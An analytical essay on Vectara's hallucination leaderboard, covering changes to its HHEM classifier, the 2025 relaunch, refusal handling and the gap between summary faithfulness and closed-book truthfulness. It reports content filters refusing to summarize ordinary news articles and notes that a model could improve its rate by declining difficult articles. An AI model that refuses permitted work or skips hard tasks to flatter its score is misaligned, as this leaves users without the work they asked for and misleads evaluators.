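# Criticisms and limits of the hallucination rate published by Amr Awadallah's company Vectara

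## How Vectara measures hallucination, and how the test has changed

Vectara is a software company that builds search and question-answering systems around large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Amr Awadallah, earlier co-founded the data company Cloudera. Since November 2023 Vectara has published a leaderboard that ranks language models by their "hallucination rate", the share of a model's summaries that contain something the source document does not support. According to Vectara's *Hallucination Detection*, a post comparing two versions of its scoring software, many organizations use the ranking to decide which models are least likely to make things up.

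Vectara writes the test and also sells products that address the problem it measures. The main one is a platform for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system fetches documents relevant to a question and a language model answers from them, rather than from what it learned in training, as it must with a closed-book question. Customers can also buy access to the software that scores the leaderboard and to a "Hallucination Corrector". In August 2025 one of Vectara's own language models, Mockingbird-2-Echo, ranked fifth on the leaderboard. None of this shows that the figures are wrong.

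### What the rate counts

Vectara's rate measures only faithfulness, which is whether a text agrees with its source document, regardless of whether that document is true. It doesn't measure factual accuracy, which is whether a statement is true of the world. *The Hallucinations Leaderboard* (2024), a separate project with a similar name, has different tasks for the two.

An example from Vectara's first test shows that a statement in a summary can be true but unfaithful to the source. The source was a single sentence identifying Veeru Devgan as an Indian stunt choreographer and film director. A Google model, PaLM-Chat, added that he was the father of the actor Ajay Devgn, which is true, and that he directed the film *Zakhm*, which is false. Both additions are unfaithful because the source mentions neither. A summary can also be faithful but wrong, as when it repeats a mistake in the newspaper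 article it summarizes.

Vectara defines hallucination inconsistently. In its post on RAG, it defines a hallucinated response as one that the supplied text does not support, but in the documentation in its *Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) leaderboard*, it refers to "factually incorrect or unrelated content". The test procedure fits the first definition.

Vectara has followed the same steps since 2023, although it has replaced most of the test's components. It sends each document in a fixed collection to the model under test, with an instruction to summarize it using only what the text contains. It then passes the document and the summary to a classifier, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), which scores the summary from 0 (no support in the document) to 1 (full support). Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination, so if 30 of 1,000 summaries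 do, the hallucination rate is 3%.

The rate is therefore the share of summaries flagged, regardless of how many errors each contains. A flagged summary with one invented date counts the same as one with six, and a score of 0.49 counts the same as a score of 0.01. Summary length also affects the rate. If a model makes an error at random in one of every 200 sentences, and the classifier catches every error, it would flag about 2% of the model's four-sentence summaries and about 4% of its eight-sentence ones, even though the error rate per sentence is the same.

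### The 2023 test and its classifiers

Vectara published the first results on 6 November 2023 in *Cut the Bull... Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a post by Simon Hughes, after whom the classifier is named. He used about 1,000 documents, mostly short news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. He instructed each model to concisely summarize the core information in the passage and to use only what the passage said.

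Vectara tested eleven models. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the lowest rate, 3.0%, followed by GPT-3.5 at 3.5%. Three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 ranged from 5.1% to 5.9%, and Anthropic's Claude 2 was at 8.5%. PaLM-Chat's rate was much higher, at 27.2%. It also wrote by far the longest summaries, averaging 221 words to GPT-4's 81, and Vectara noted that it often added information missing from the source. PaLM, which wrote shorter summaries and had a rate of 12.1%, did this too. Given a short report that police had found plants in "an elaborate grow house", PaLM wrote that they were cannabis plants worth an estimated £100,000.

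The classifier behind those figures, HHEM-1.0, was a small language model that could read at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), fewer than many news articles contain. In April 2024 Vectara announced HHEM-2.0, which removed that limit and added French and German. Vectara later recalculated the whole leaderboard with its successor, HHEM-2.1. The post announcing the change, *HHEM 2.1*, includes a summary of the film *Boyhood* that names a director and a co-writer whom the source passage never mentions. The open version of HHEM-1.0 had rated this summary faithful, with a near-perfect score of 0.9788, but HHEM-2.1 gave it 0.2576 and rated it hallucinated.

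The effect on the published rates was large. Six models from the launch table were still listed on Vectara's GitHub page, *hallucination-leaderboard*, on 12 August 2025. Their average summary lengths and answer rates matched the 2023 figures to the decimal, so Vectara had almost certainly rescored the old summaries.

| Model | November 2023 (HHEM-1.0) | August 2025 (HHEM-2.1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.0% | 1.8% |
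| GPT-3.5 | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.9% | 10.5% |
| Claude 2 | 8.5% | 17.4% |

GPT-4's rate fell by two fifths while Claude 2's doubled. Some of the movement may come from the set of articles used for scoring, which shifted as models joined and left the list, but that could hardly double a rate, so most of it must come from the classifier. Anyone who took the two lists as a record of changes in the models would conclude that Claude 2 had become much less reliable, when only the scoring had changed.

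The next version, HHEM-2.3, handles longer documents and works in 11 languages. Vectara offers it only as a paid service; the free alternative is a weaker model, HHEM-2.1-Open.

### The November 2025 relaunch

By August 2025 the old test barely separated the best models. Twenty-five of them had rates between 0.6% and 1.9%. Vectara was by then calculating the rates on 831 articles, so the range ran from about five flagged summaries to about sixteen. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had a rate of 1.4%, and GPT-3.5, a model several generations older, had 1.9%, a difference of about four summaries. With so few articles, the margin of error on GPT-5's rate is roughly 0.8 percentage points either way, which is larger than the difference between the two models.

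Vectara gave this bunching as a main reason for rebuilding the test. *Introducing the Next Generation of Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard*, by Ahmed Awadallah (not the chief executive) and Ofer Mendelevitch, announced the new version in November 2025. It replaces the old collection with more than 7,700 articles, which Vectara keeps private, from ten fields: technology, stocks, sports, science, politics, medicine, law, finance, education and business. The longest run to 32,000 tokens. About half are what Vectara calls low-complexity texts, such as a first-person article about panic attacks. The other half are harder, such as a page from a chip manual explaining which pins determine how a device starts up.

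The prompt also became stricter. Vectara now tells the model not to infer anything or use its own knowledge, and to keep the summary to at most 20% of the original's length. If the model cannot summarize the text, it is told to return a set sentence.

Rates rose, as Vectara had expected, but very unevenly. GPT-5 went from 1.4% to over 10%. The August figure was for the high setting, and the relaunch post does not specify one, but even at its minimal setting GPT-5 had scored only 4.9% on the old test. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b went from 2.4% to over 10%, and xAI's Grok-4 from 4.8% to over 10%. Google's small, cheap Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite rose only from 2.9% to 3.3%. It had ranked 44th in August and now led Vectara's chart of the best 25 models. Google's newly released Gemini-3-pro, at 13.6%, did not make the chart.

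The jump in rates has no single known cause, because several things changed at once. Vectara prefers the explanation that the articles are harder, and results within the new test support it, since rates are higher on longer articles and on the complex half of the collection. But every model summarized the same articles, so difficulty alone does not explain why one model's rate rose by 0.4 points and another's by more than 8. The difference must come partly from how particular models write summaries under these conditions.

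The new prompt's effect on hallucination rates is harder to judge. HHEM receives the article and the summary but not the prompt, so the prompt's rule against inference does not make the scoring stricter. If models obeyed the rule, their rates should go down. The length cap could raise them, because a model that uses its full allowance of one fifth of a very long article has more chances to make errors than one that writes the 80 or so words typical of the old test.

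The classifier probably changed too. The August list used HHEM-2.1, while the relaunch post mentions only Vectara's commercial HHEM, without a version number. Vectara's undated comparison of versions names HHEM-2.3 as the leaderboard's scorer, as does DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*, a software agency's profile of the project as of 11 May 2026. The exact date of the switch is unclear, but switching at the relaunch would have made sense, since Vectara had described HHEM-2.1 as handling up to 4,096 tokens and the longest new articles are about eight times that. The switch could have changed results noticeably, as the previous change of classifier did for Claude 2.

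Separating these causes would require something like re-scoring the old summaries with HHEM-2.3 or running the old prompt on the new articles. Without that, rates from before and after November 2025 come from different tests, and the rise in GPT-5's figure is not evidence that GPT-5 got worse. By May 2026 the list covered more than 100 models and, according to DEV.co, still used a collection of over 7,700 documents.

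### Refusals

Models sometimes decline to summarize a document, and the relaunch changed how Vectara handles these refusals. Vectara reports each model's answer rate, the share of documents it summarized. In the old test, most refusals came from content filters reacting to mentions of violence or pornography in otherwise ordinary news stories. To keep the comparison fair, Vectara scored only the documents that every model had summarized. This left 831 documents, because at least one model had declined each of the other 169.

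The advantage of this was that every model was scored on the same articles. But if one model declined to summarize an article, it was dropped for all of them, so a model's rate depended slightly on which others were on the list. Vectara acknowledged an example in *hallucination leaderboard*, an early version of its GitHub page. GPT-4 Turbo appeared level with GPT-4, but both models had summarized every document, and on the full set Turbo was about 0.3% worse.

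Since the relaunch, Vectara has scored each model on the articles it answered. Articles are no longer excluded because of another model's filter, but two models may now have rates based on different articles, and a model can improve its rate by declining the difficult ones. Vectara concedes this and says that the answer rate would show it, though only to readers who check that column as well as the hallucination rate.

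Microsoft's Phi-4 is an example of how much the answer rate can matter. On the old test, it answered everything and had a hallucination rate of 4.7%. On the relaunched list, its hallucination rate is 3.7%, an apparent improvement on a harder test, but its answer rate is 80.7%. Out of every 1,000 articles, Phi-4 summarized 807, and HHEM flagged about 30 of those summaries. Counting the 193 articles without summaries as failures too would give about 223 failures, or 22%.

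That is the harshest possible reading, and it is wrong for some purposes, because a user who gets no summary has not received a false one. A milder assumption is that Phi-4 would have summarized the missing articles and hallucinated on one in ten of them. Its rate would then be about 4.9%, slightly worse than on the old test instead of better. The published figures don't show which articles Phi-4 declined, so it is unclear which estimate is closer.

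Vectara dealt with the problem in its chart of the best 25 models by leaving out any model with an answer rate below 95%, such as Phi-4. A model can still skip 5% of the articles and qualify, which is a larger share than the first-place model's 3.3% hallucination rate.

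## Whether a summarizing test shows how truthful a model is

The hallucination rate is direct evidence only of faithfulness. Vectara has drawn a larger conclusion from it. In its leaderboard documentation it has described summarizing, since November 2023, as "a good analogue to determine how truthful the models are overall". The argument has four steps:

1. Nobody can tell whether a model has hallucinated without a source to check it against. An arbitrary question has no such source, because outsiders do not know what data the model learned from.
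2. A summary does have one, the article.
3. A model's faithfulness to an article is a good guide to its truthfulness in general.
4. In a RAG system the model's job is to summarize search results, so the rate is also a good guide to its accuracy there.

The summarizing test leads to two conclusions, one about retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) and one about truthfulness, and they need different evidence. The conclusion about RAG is modest, because the model reads a supplied text both in the test and in RAG. In its launch post, Vectara drew only this conclusion and made it conditional, saying the rate could help estimate how accurate systems such as Bing Chat are "when provided with accurate search results". The conclusion about truthfulness is much broader because it also covers closed-book questions, where the model has no text to be faithful to.

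### Checking answers without a source document

Vectara is right that a tester needs something to check an answer against, but the model does not have to see it. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short questions with known answers. A typical question is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno). Two people answered each question independently, and OpenAI dropped the questions on which they disagreed. A third person then answered a random sample of 1,000 questions, and OpenAI estimated that about 3% of the questions in the set were faulty.

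A language model grades SimpleQA by comparing each answer with the reference answer. This also addresses another of Vectara's concerns, that judging answers without a source would require a model at least as large as the ones being tested. The grader only has to recognize whether two short answers match.

In its FAQ, Vectara explains why it did not test models on well-known facts. It says that outsiders cannot tell whether a model is recalling its training data or guessing, that "well known" has no clear definition, and that most models recall such facts easily anyway. The unnamed writer adds, from "admittedly subjective experience", that most hallucinations concern facts that people rarely discuss or on which the model has conflicting information.

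Later test designers dealt with much of this. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) presents four tests from Google, including FACTS Parametric, a set of closed-book questions. Its designers used only questions with answers in Wikipedia, which most developers are thought to include in their training data, and kept only those that five openly available models had all failed. A wrong answer is false regardless of what the model read in training, though a correct one may still be a lucky guess.

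Vectara's remark about obscure facts weakens its broad conclusion. If most hallucinations concern such facts, a test that gives the model the facts it needs leaves out the situation in which models hallucinate most.

### How far RAG is summarizing

Generalizing from summarizing to RAG is easier to defend, since both tasks require a model to read a text and add nothing to it. But a RAG system also has to do things that Vectara's test leaves out. It has to answer a particular question, and decline if the documents don't contain the answer. The search may also return documents that disagree, or a document with errors that a faithful answer would repeat. Vectara's condition that search results be accurate excludes that last case, but inaccurate results are a common source of error in real systems.

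The old test was especially far from this. Its median article was about 217 words long, and each model summarized one article at a time, according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025). The relaunched test still gives the model a single text to summarize.

Vectara's own staff have treated summaries as only a partial test. In the documentation they mention that models sometimes attribute a statement to the wrong search result. They promise a separate leaderboard for citations and say they will look to extend the existing test to summaries of several documents. Tamber and colleagues, most of whom worked at Vectara, had labelled data that covered only summaries, so they added two tasks to the company's later scoring method: answering questions from supplied passages and describing a business from structured data.

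### The copying objection

A program that pasted sentences from the article would have a hallucination rate of zero. The newsletter *The Prompt* raised this objection, and Vectara accepts it ("Absolutely"). It replies that summary quality is a separate matter for other tests, and that a model that only copied would do badly at any other task. It recommends against using the rate as "a standalone metric". Tamber and colleagues concede the same point and call quality "somewhat orthogonal" to faithfulness.

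This is a reasonable defence of a faithfulness measure. Very short summaries do not guarantee a low rate. Google's Flan-T5-large averaged 21 words per summary on the August 2025 list and had a rate of 18.3%. The length limit in the new prompt also stops a model from pasting a whole article, though it could still paste a few sentences.

The objection is stronger against the claim about truthfulness. A copying program stores no facts about the world, so it could not answer any closed-book question, yet it would come first in a ranking that Vectara presents as a guide to how truthful models are.

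FACTS Grounding, the part of the Google suite closest to Vectara's test, partly addresses this problem by failing responses that are faithful but evasive. In one example from Cheng and colleagues, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the response is only that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". This is faithful to the source but gets no credit because it doesn't give the reasons. A response that answered the question by copying a sentence from the source would still pass.

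### What other tests count as a hallucination

The linguist Emily Bender objected in New Scientist in May 2025 that a summarizing test shows nothing about how often models are wrong in other tasks.

Vectara argues in its documentation that it would be surprising if a model hallucinated only while summarizing. It says that many other tasks, such as writing an email that covers certain points, also require a model to rework information faithfully, and that a model that adds material to a summary has disobeyed an instruction and will probably disobey others. This argument is plausible for tasks in which the user supplies the information, but much less plausible for closed-book questions, where models usually go wrong by guessing when they do not know the answer.

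Other benchmarks can test who is right, but they measure different things. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, the technical document released with the models in April 2025, reports results on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, an internal set of questions about people. The software developer Simon Willison noted that, as far as he could tell, OpenAI had shared no further details of PersonQA. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a harder test from the testing company Artificial Analysis, asked models 6,000 expert-level questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and told them to answer only if confident.

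| Test | Task | What counts as a hallucination or failure |
|---|---|---|
| Vectara | Summarize a supplied article | A summary that HHEM scores below 0.5 |
| PersonQA | Answer questions about people | An answer OpenAI counts as hallucinated; the exact rule is not public |
| SimpleQA | Answer short closed-book questions | An incorrect answer; declining is a separate category |
| AA-Omniscience | Answer expert closed-book questions | Incorrect answers, as a share of all questions not answered correctly |
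| FACTS Parametric | Answer closed-book questions from Wikipedia | No hallucination rate; the main score is the share answered correctly |
| FACTS Grounding | Write a long response from a supplied document | Any unsupported claim, or an evasive response |

FACTS has two further tests, one on images and one in which the model runs web searches.

The choice of formula can change which model looks more truthful. In the first SimpleQA results from Wei and colleagues, Anthropic's small Claude 3 Haiku answered 5.1% of questions correctly and 19.6% incorrectly, and declined the rest. GPT-4o answered 38.2% correctly and 60.8% incorrectly. Haiku gave about a third as many wrong answers as GPT-4o. But Haiku got 79% of the questions it attempted wrong, while GPT-4o got 61% wrong. Under the AA-Omniscience formula, Haiku's rate would be 21% and GPT-4o's 98%.

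The error rates are not comparable either. SimpleQA includes only questions that at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models got wrong, so a 50% error rate on it does not mean that a model is wrong about half of everything people ask it. For the same reason, the much higher error rates on closed-book tests do not refute the analogy. Vectara's test can still be a good guide to closed-book performance if it ranks models in the same order.

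### The same models on different tests

OpenAI's o1, o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in steps before answering, have scores on three of these tests. The SimpleQA figures here come from The Star's *AI is getting more powerful, but its hallucinations are getting worse*, a reprint of a New York Times article from May 2025.

| Model | PersonQA: correct | PersonQA: hallucinated | SimpleQA: hallucinated | Vectara, August 2025 |
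|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 44% | 2.4% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 51% | 6.8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 79% | 4.6% |

The o1 model did best on all three tests. The o4-mini model was clearly the worst on both of OpenAI's tests but did better than o3 on Vectara's.

OpenAI's explanation, which Willison quotes, is that smaller models such as o4-mini know less and so hallucinate more, while o3 makes more claims overall and therefore gets more right and more wrong. That would account for the swap, because knowing little about public figures hurts a model badly on PersonQA but only slightly when it summarizes an article that contains everything the summary needs.

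But this reversal is weaker evidence than it looks. On 831 articles, Vectara's rates correspond to about 57 flagged summaries for o3 and 38 for o4-mini, a difference that could be partly chance. Vectara also listed o4-mini at a low reasoning setting, where its rate was 6.8%, the same as o3's. The models' order on PersonQA also depends on the formula. If OpenAI's figures are both shares of all questions, the AA-Omniscience formula would give 30% for o1, 80% for o3 and 75% for o4-mini, the same order as Vectara's.

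The gap is larger when o3 is compared with GPT-4o. *OpenAIs o3 and o4-mini hallucinate way higher than previous models* (2025), a news article, gives GPT-4o a PersonQA rate of 30%, almost as high as o3's 33%. On Vectara's test, GPT-4o's rate was 1.5%, less than a quarter of o3's.

The results from AA-Omniscience differ more sharply from Vectara's. On Vectara's August 2025 list, GPT-5 at its high setting had a rate of 1.4%, a third of Claude Opus 4.1's 4.2%. When Jackson and colleagues tested the same two models, GPT-5 answered slightly more questions correctly, 39% to 36%, but its hallucination rate was 81%, while Opus's overall score implies a rate of about 49%. Claude was much more likely to decline questions it couldn't answer correctly, which a summarizing test can barely measure.

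The leading models in 2026 still differ in how readily they decline to answer. The main AA-Omniscience score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The best score at launch was 4.8. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that by late April 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 33, Claude Opus 4.7 26 and GPT-5.5 20. GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly than its rivals but also gave more wrong answers, because it declined less often.

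The FACTS results are the most useful, because the same team ran document-based and closed-book tests on the same fifteen models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1% on grounding and 30.6% on closed-book questions, while o3 scored 36.2% and 57.1%. Each model led the other by about 26 points on one of the tests, with margins of error of two or three points. Cheng and colleagues warn that a model good at summarizing a document may be poor at recalling facts, and the reverse.

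Ten of the fifteen models were also on Vectara's August 2025 list, so their rankings can be compared. A rank correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. Vectara's rates have a rank correlation of about 0.7 with the FACTS Grounding scores and about −0.1 with the closed-book scores. Ranking the models by their share of wrong closed-book answers instead of correct ones still gives a correlation of about zero.

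Ten models is a small sample, so a moderate relationship with the closed-book scores remains possible. The result for grounding also depends on matching the right versions, and it falls to about 0.45 with Vectara's figure for GPT-5 at its minimal setting. Still, the pattern fits the modest conclusion far better than the broad one. Bender's "nothing" is probably too strong for tasks that supply a document, but it looks close to right for closed-book questions.

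Even among document-based tests, a model can do badly on one and well on another. Gemini 3 Pro did badly on Vectara's relaunched test, with a hallucination rate of 13.6%, but it had the highest overall score in FACTS and came fourth of fifteen models on the grounding test, with 69.0%. It may have helped Gemini 3 Pro that Google built FACTS and uses a Gemini model as one of the judges, but the tasks and scoring rules also differ. Running searches is a further skill. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on grounding but thirteenth on the FACTS search test, while o3 came fourteenth on grounding and fourth on search.

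These results count against using Vectara's ranking to choose a model for questions it must answer from memory. They don't show that Vectara scored the summaries wrongly. A model can be faithful to documents and still be unreliable from memory, and someone choosing a model to summarize contracts has good reason to care more about its faithfulness to documents.

Closed-book tests are no better at measuring overall truthfulness. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) replaced SimpleQA with a 1,000-question version because the original had wrong answers in its key, repeated questions and a bias towards certain topics. Wei and colleagues had left open whether accuracy in short answers carries over to long ones. ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) found in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* that it often doesn't. They asked 16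 models the same factual questions, both separately and within longer requests, and the answers systematically failed to match. A model might give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked only for that, but get it wrong in an account of his life. "How truthful the models are overall" may not be a single quantity that one test could estimate.

### Awadallah's prediction

In the same New York Times article, Amr Awadallah said more broadly of AI systems, "Despite our best efforts, they will always hallucinate." He added, "That will never go away." He did not respond there to criticism of the leaderboard. Vectara replies on copying and well-known facts in its documentation, but those replies don't carry his name.

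The leaderboard gives only limited support to Awadallah's prediction that models will always hallucinate. Every model on the August 2025 list had a rate above zero, but the lowest was 0.6%, compared with 1.8% for GPT-4 under the same scoring. Past results also cannot rule out a future model that reaches zero. A classifier that sometimes flags faithful summaries would report a rate above zero even for a model that made no errors.

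The trend is also unclear. According to The Star, rates in Vectara's first test ran from 3% to 27%, and companies such as OpenAI and Google brought theirs down to around 1% or 2% before rates rose again with newer reasoning models. Part of that fall came from Vectara's change of classifier, not from better models. The rise is better supported, because the same scoring produced the low rates, o3's 6.8% and the 14.3% of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. But o3-mini, also a reasoning model, had a rate of only 0.8% at its high setting.

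The claim that language models will "always" hallucinate has to rest on how they work. According to the article, they use probabilities to guess the best response and do not follow rules written by engineers. Vectara's figures add evidence that models invent material even when given the source text, so supplying the right documents, as RAG does, has not been enough to stop it.

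## Which unsupported statements should count

Even as a measure of faithfulness alone, the hallucination rate combines very different kinds of unsupported statement. In examples from Vectara's launch post, PaLM added cannabis and a £100,000 value to a police report, and PaLM-Chat added details about the film director Veeru Devgan. PaLM-Chat also listed Devgan's brother Anil as his son. The newsletter *The Prompt* raised a milder case, in which a model writes "Madrid, capital of Spain" when the article says only "Madrid".

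All of these additions are unfaithful, but they differ in whether they are true and in the harm they could do.

| Addition | True? | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Madrid is the capital of Spain | Yes | Almost none |
| Devgan is Ajay Devgn's father | Yes | Almost none |
| The plants were cannabis | Very probably | Serious if wrong, since police had arrested a man |
| The plants were worth £100,000 | Unknown | A reader may repeat an invented figure |
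| Devgan is Anil Devgan's father | No | A false family tie |
| Devgan directed *Zakhm* | No | A false credit |

The rate does not reflect these differences. If HHEM flags PaLM's summary, the summary counts as one hallucination, whether the cause was the inference about cannabis, the invented price or both.

### FaithBench's four labels

Vectara's own researchers have proposed a way to separate these cases. Bao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FaithBench*, collected human labels for 750 summaries, written by ten models from 75 articles in the old leaderboard collection. They chose articles on which automatic detectors often disagreed, so these summaries are harder to judge than most. They used four labels:

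- **Consistent:** the source supports everything in the summary.
- **Benign:** the summary clearly adds something, but common knowledge or sound reasoning supports it, and a reader would accept or welcome it. An example is writing "Joe Biden" when the source says "President Biden".
- **Questionable:** people may disagree about whether it is a hallucination at all. An example is saying a train was "almost 3 hours" late when the source says 2 hours 45 minutes.
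- **Unwanted:** the summary contradicts the source, or adds something that is neither inferable from it nor factual. If the source says only that someone ordered a pizza, "The pizza is yummy" is unwanted.

Eleven people labelled the summaries, most of them specialists in hallucination detection. Two or three of them read each summary, marked and labelled every suspect phrase, and noted their reasons. Each annotator's verdict on a summary was the worst label they had given to any phrase in it. They worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements, but nobody had to change their labels.

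Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement expected by chance. In the first round, alpha was sometimes as low as 0, and discussion raised it considerably. Alpha was 0.749 for the two clearest labels, consistent and unwanted. It was 0.679 with benign as a third category, and 0.582 when they merged benign with consistent and made questionable the third category. A common rule of thumb is that alpha should be at least 0.8, with about 0.67 as the minimum even for tentative conclusions. So specialists who had discussed their disagreements still often differed over the borderline cases.

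Two of Vectara's published examples are inconsistent about which unsupported additions are benign. One source, dated February 2020, reported 77,984 confirmed cases in China and elsewhere, and the summary called them cases of "the disease". In the 2024 preprint of FaithBench, Bao, Li and colleagues call this an unwanted hallucination because the source does not say that the cases involve a disease. In a later Vectara post, a summary of a similar report from March 2020 added the name "COVID-19". Vectara called that addition benign, although it is more specific than "the disease".

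The choice of labels also changes the ranking of models. The table gives the share of each model's 75 summaries that count as hallucinated, with its rank among the ten models in brackets.

| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted and questionable | All three, including benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% (1) | 53% (1) | 67% (2) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44% (2) | 53% (1) | 61% (1) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% (3) | 61% (4) | 83% (7) |
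| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56% (6) | 64% (5) | 69% (4) |
| Command-R | 68% (8) | 84% (10) | 92% (10) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved the most when benign additions were counted. They were the worst problem in 16 of its 75 summaries, compared with 4 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Claude did better than Gemini on unwanted hallucinations alone but worse when benign ones were included. Vectara's leaderboard ranked Gemini fourth and Claude sixth among these ten models, which is the wrong order for a reader who cares only about unwanted hallucinations, at least on these difficult articles.

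Most models moved less. The rank correlation between the strictest and most lenient counts is about 0.85. Some changes depend on very few summaries. For example, GPT-3.5 leads GPT-4o by four summaries in the last column.

### The case of DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Vectara measured a hallucination rate of 14.3% for R1 and 3.9% for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3, which lacked the reasoning training. Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* also reports rates from pairs of LLM judges, which are general language models prompted to grade the summaries. Depending on the pair, the rates were 3.1% to 4.4% for R1 and 2.0% to 3.0% for V3. R1's rate was still higher, but by little more than one percentage point instead of ten.

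Vectara first suggested that R1 wrote many borderline summaries, but its own figures make that doubtful. R1's average HHEM score was 0.82 and its median was 0.91. If the summaries that passed averaged about 0.9, the flagged ones must have averaged roughly 0.3, well below the 0.5 cut-off.

In a second post, Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, Chenyu Xu and Ofer Mendelevitch first tested whether reasoning was the cause. When they inserted R1's written reasoning into V3's prompt, V3's hallucination rate fell slightly, to 3.3%. Telling V3 to think step by step reduced it to 1.5%. They concluded that reasoning was probably not the main cause.

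They then randomly selected 50 articles for which HHEM had flagged only one of the two models' summaries, and five people reviewed both summaries of each article.

| Model | Summaries reviewed | Hallucinated | Benign | Not benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 | 46 | 33 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50 | 19 | 7 | 12 |

R1 had more than twice as many hallucinated summaries, but benign hallucinations accounted for almost the entire difference. In one summary, R1 called the television programme *Weekly Idol* South Korean, and in another it called the film *Rio* animated. Both descriptions are true, but neither was in the source. R1 also summarized the grow house report that PaLM had summarized in 2023. Like PaLM, it wrote "cannabis", but it didn't invent a price. Vectara called this behaviour "overhelping".

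The sample can't show either model's overall rate because it leaves out every article for which HHEM classified both models' summaries the same way. HHEM flagged R1 far more often, so R1's summary must have been the flagged one in most pairs. Xu and Mendelevitch acknowledge that this may have inflated R1's benign share, which was 72%. If 72% of all R1's flagged summaries were benign, they would account for about 10 percentage points of its 14.3% hallucination rate, leaving about 4 points that were not benign.

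That is close to the LLM judges' result. On the 50 R1 summaries, a judge with a simple prompt agreed with the human reviewers only 14% of the time, because it missed most of the benign additions. HHEM agreed 88% of the time. The two methods may have differed over R1 largely because HHEM counted benign additions and the judges did not.

Three projects involving Vectara staff each treated benign hallucinations differently. Vectara counted HHEM's ability to catch them as a reason to prefer it. In FaithBench, Bao and colleagues grouped benign summaries with consistent ones, so flagging a benign addition lowered a detector's score. Tamber and colleagues left benign summaries out when they compared detectors.

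### Whether harmless additions should count

One reason to count even plausible additions is that someone summarizing a contract or a patient's records may want none. People can use common knowledge to confirm that Madrid is the capital of Spain, but not to fill a gap in a private record. If a doctor records that a patient has diabetes and the model's summary specifies type 2, the addition will be right for most patients but wrong for some, and the reader of the summary can't tell that the model added it.

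The FaithBench results give little support to the argument that models that often add true details might also be more likely to add false ones, though PaLM-Chat did both in one paragraph about Veeru Devgan. Across the ten models, those with more benign additions did not generally have more unwanted hallucinations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the most summaries with only benign additions and tied for the third-fewest with unwanted hallucinations. This is weak evidence, because a summary with both kinds gets only the worse label, so some benign additions are not counted.

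The combined total is misleading for a reader who wants to know which model is more truthful. R1's rate was almost four times V3's, but the human review suggests that most of the difference came from true statements that R1 should have left out. Including them is a failure to follow instructions, which matters in some uses, but most people who hear that a model hallucinates think of false statements.

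The prompt Vectara introduced in 2025 partly answers the objection. It includes the rule "Do not infer", so a model that adds "cannabis" or "capital of Spain" clearly breaks the instructions, and Vectara can fairly count the addition against it. But the rate still doesn't distinguish harmless breaches from false statements.

The rule is also hard to follow literally, because summarizing often requires some inference. One FaithBench source gives the share of minority students at the University of Mississippi and the number of nations its international students come from. The summary says the university has a diverse student body. Bao and colleagues label this a benign hallucination, since the source never assesses diversity. A model that avoided every such generalization could do little more than shorten the original sentences.

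Publishing separate rates for benign and unwanted hallucinations would be more informative, but Vectara has no reliable way to tell them apart automatically. Tamber and colleagues tried with FaithJudge, which gives an LLM judge human-labelled summaries of the same article before it evaluates a new one. Of 84 summaries that people had labelled benign, the judge classified only 10 as benign, 51 as consistent and 23 as unwanted. The researchers therefore use FaithJudge only for a yes-or-no verdict. On that test it passed 50 of the 84 summaries and flagged 34, so whether a benign addition counts against a model depends heavily on the judge.

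### One error fails the whole summary

*The Prompt* also said that the test might be unfair to models that write more detailed and paraphrased summaries, because models that copy text seem to do better. Detailed summaries are also at a disadvantage because they are longer, and one unsupported statement is enough to fail the whole summary.

If a model gets 1% of its claims wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that a summary with *n* claims contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 4.9% for 5 claims and 14.0% for 15, although the error rate per claim is the same.

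Differences of this size occurred in the 2023 test. If a claim takes about 15 words, GPT-4's average summary of 81 words had about 5 claims and PaLM-Chat's average of 221 words had about 15. Length alone could nearly triple the rate, but PaLM-Chat's rate was nine times GPT-4's, so PaLM-Chat was also less faithful per claim.

More surprisingly, Google's two models switch order when errors are counted per claim. PaLM had a hallucination rate of 12.1% and PaLM-Chat 27.2%, but PaLM's summaries averaged only 36 words. Under the same assumptions, PaLM made an error in about 5% of its claims and PaLM-Chat in about 2%. The exact figures depend on how many words are counted as one claim, but the order is reversed for any number that is the same for both models.

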